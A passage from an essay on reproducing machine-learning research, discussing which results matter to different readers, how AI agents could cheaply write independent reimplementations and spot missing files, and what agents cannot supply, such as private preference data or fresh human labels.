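Which results matter also depends on what the reader wants to know. A developer who plans to build a method from its description should care about how the average reimplementation performs, because a method that usually fails when competent people reimplement it is a bad choice even if the original result was genuine. Someone who will use the released code only needs to know whether that code works.

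### What cheap checking could change

Writing several independent implementations of a paper used to take months of skilled work. If an agent can produce one overnight, a reviewer or a reproducibility track could ask for five and see how much their results vary. Agents can also find many missing files and settings by comparing a paper with its code, without running anything. Authors could do this before submission, when they can still fix the problem, and it would probably catch some of the details that took Huang and colleagues so long to work out.

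The training runs would cost the same no matter how quickly an agent wrote the program. A smaller run may help find bugs but, as with MONA, it may end before the behaviour in question appears.

Agents can't supply preference pairs that a company keeps private or restore a judge model that its owner has shut down. They can generate substitute preferences, but training a policy on them tests a different claim. Checking how often people prefer the OpenAI summariser's output would still mean hiring labellers again.
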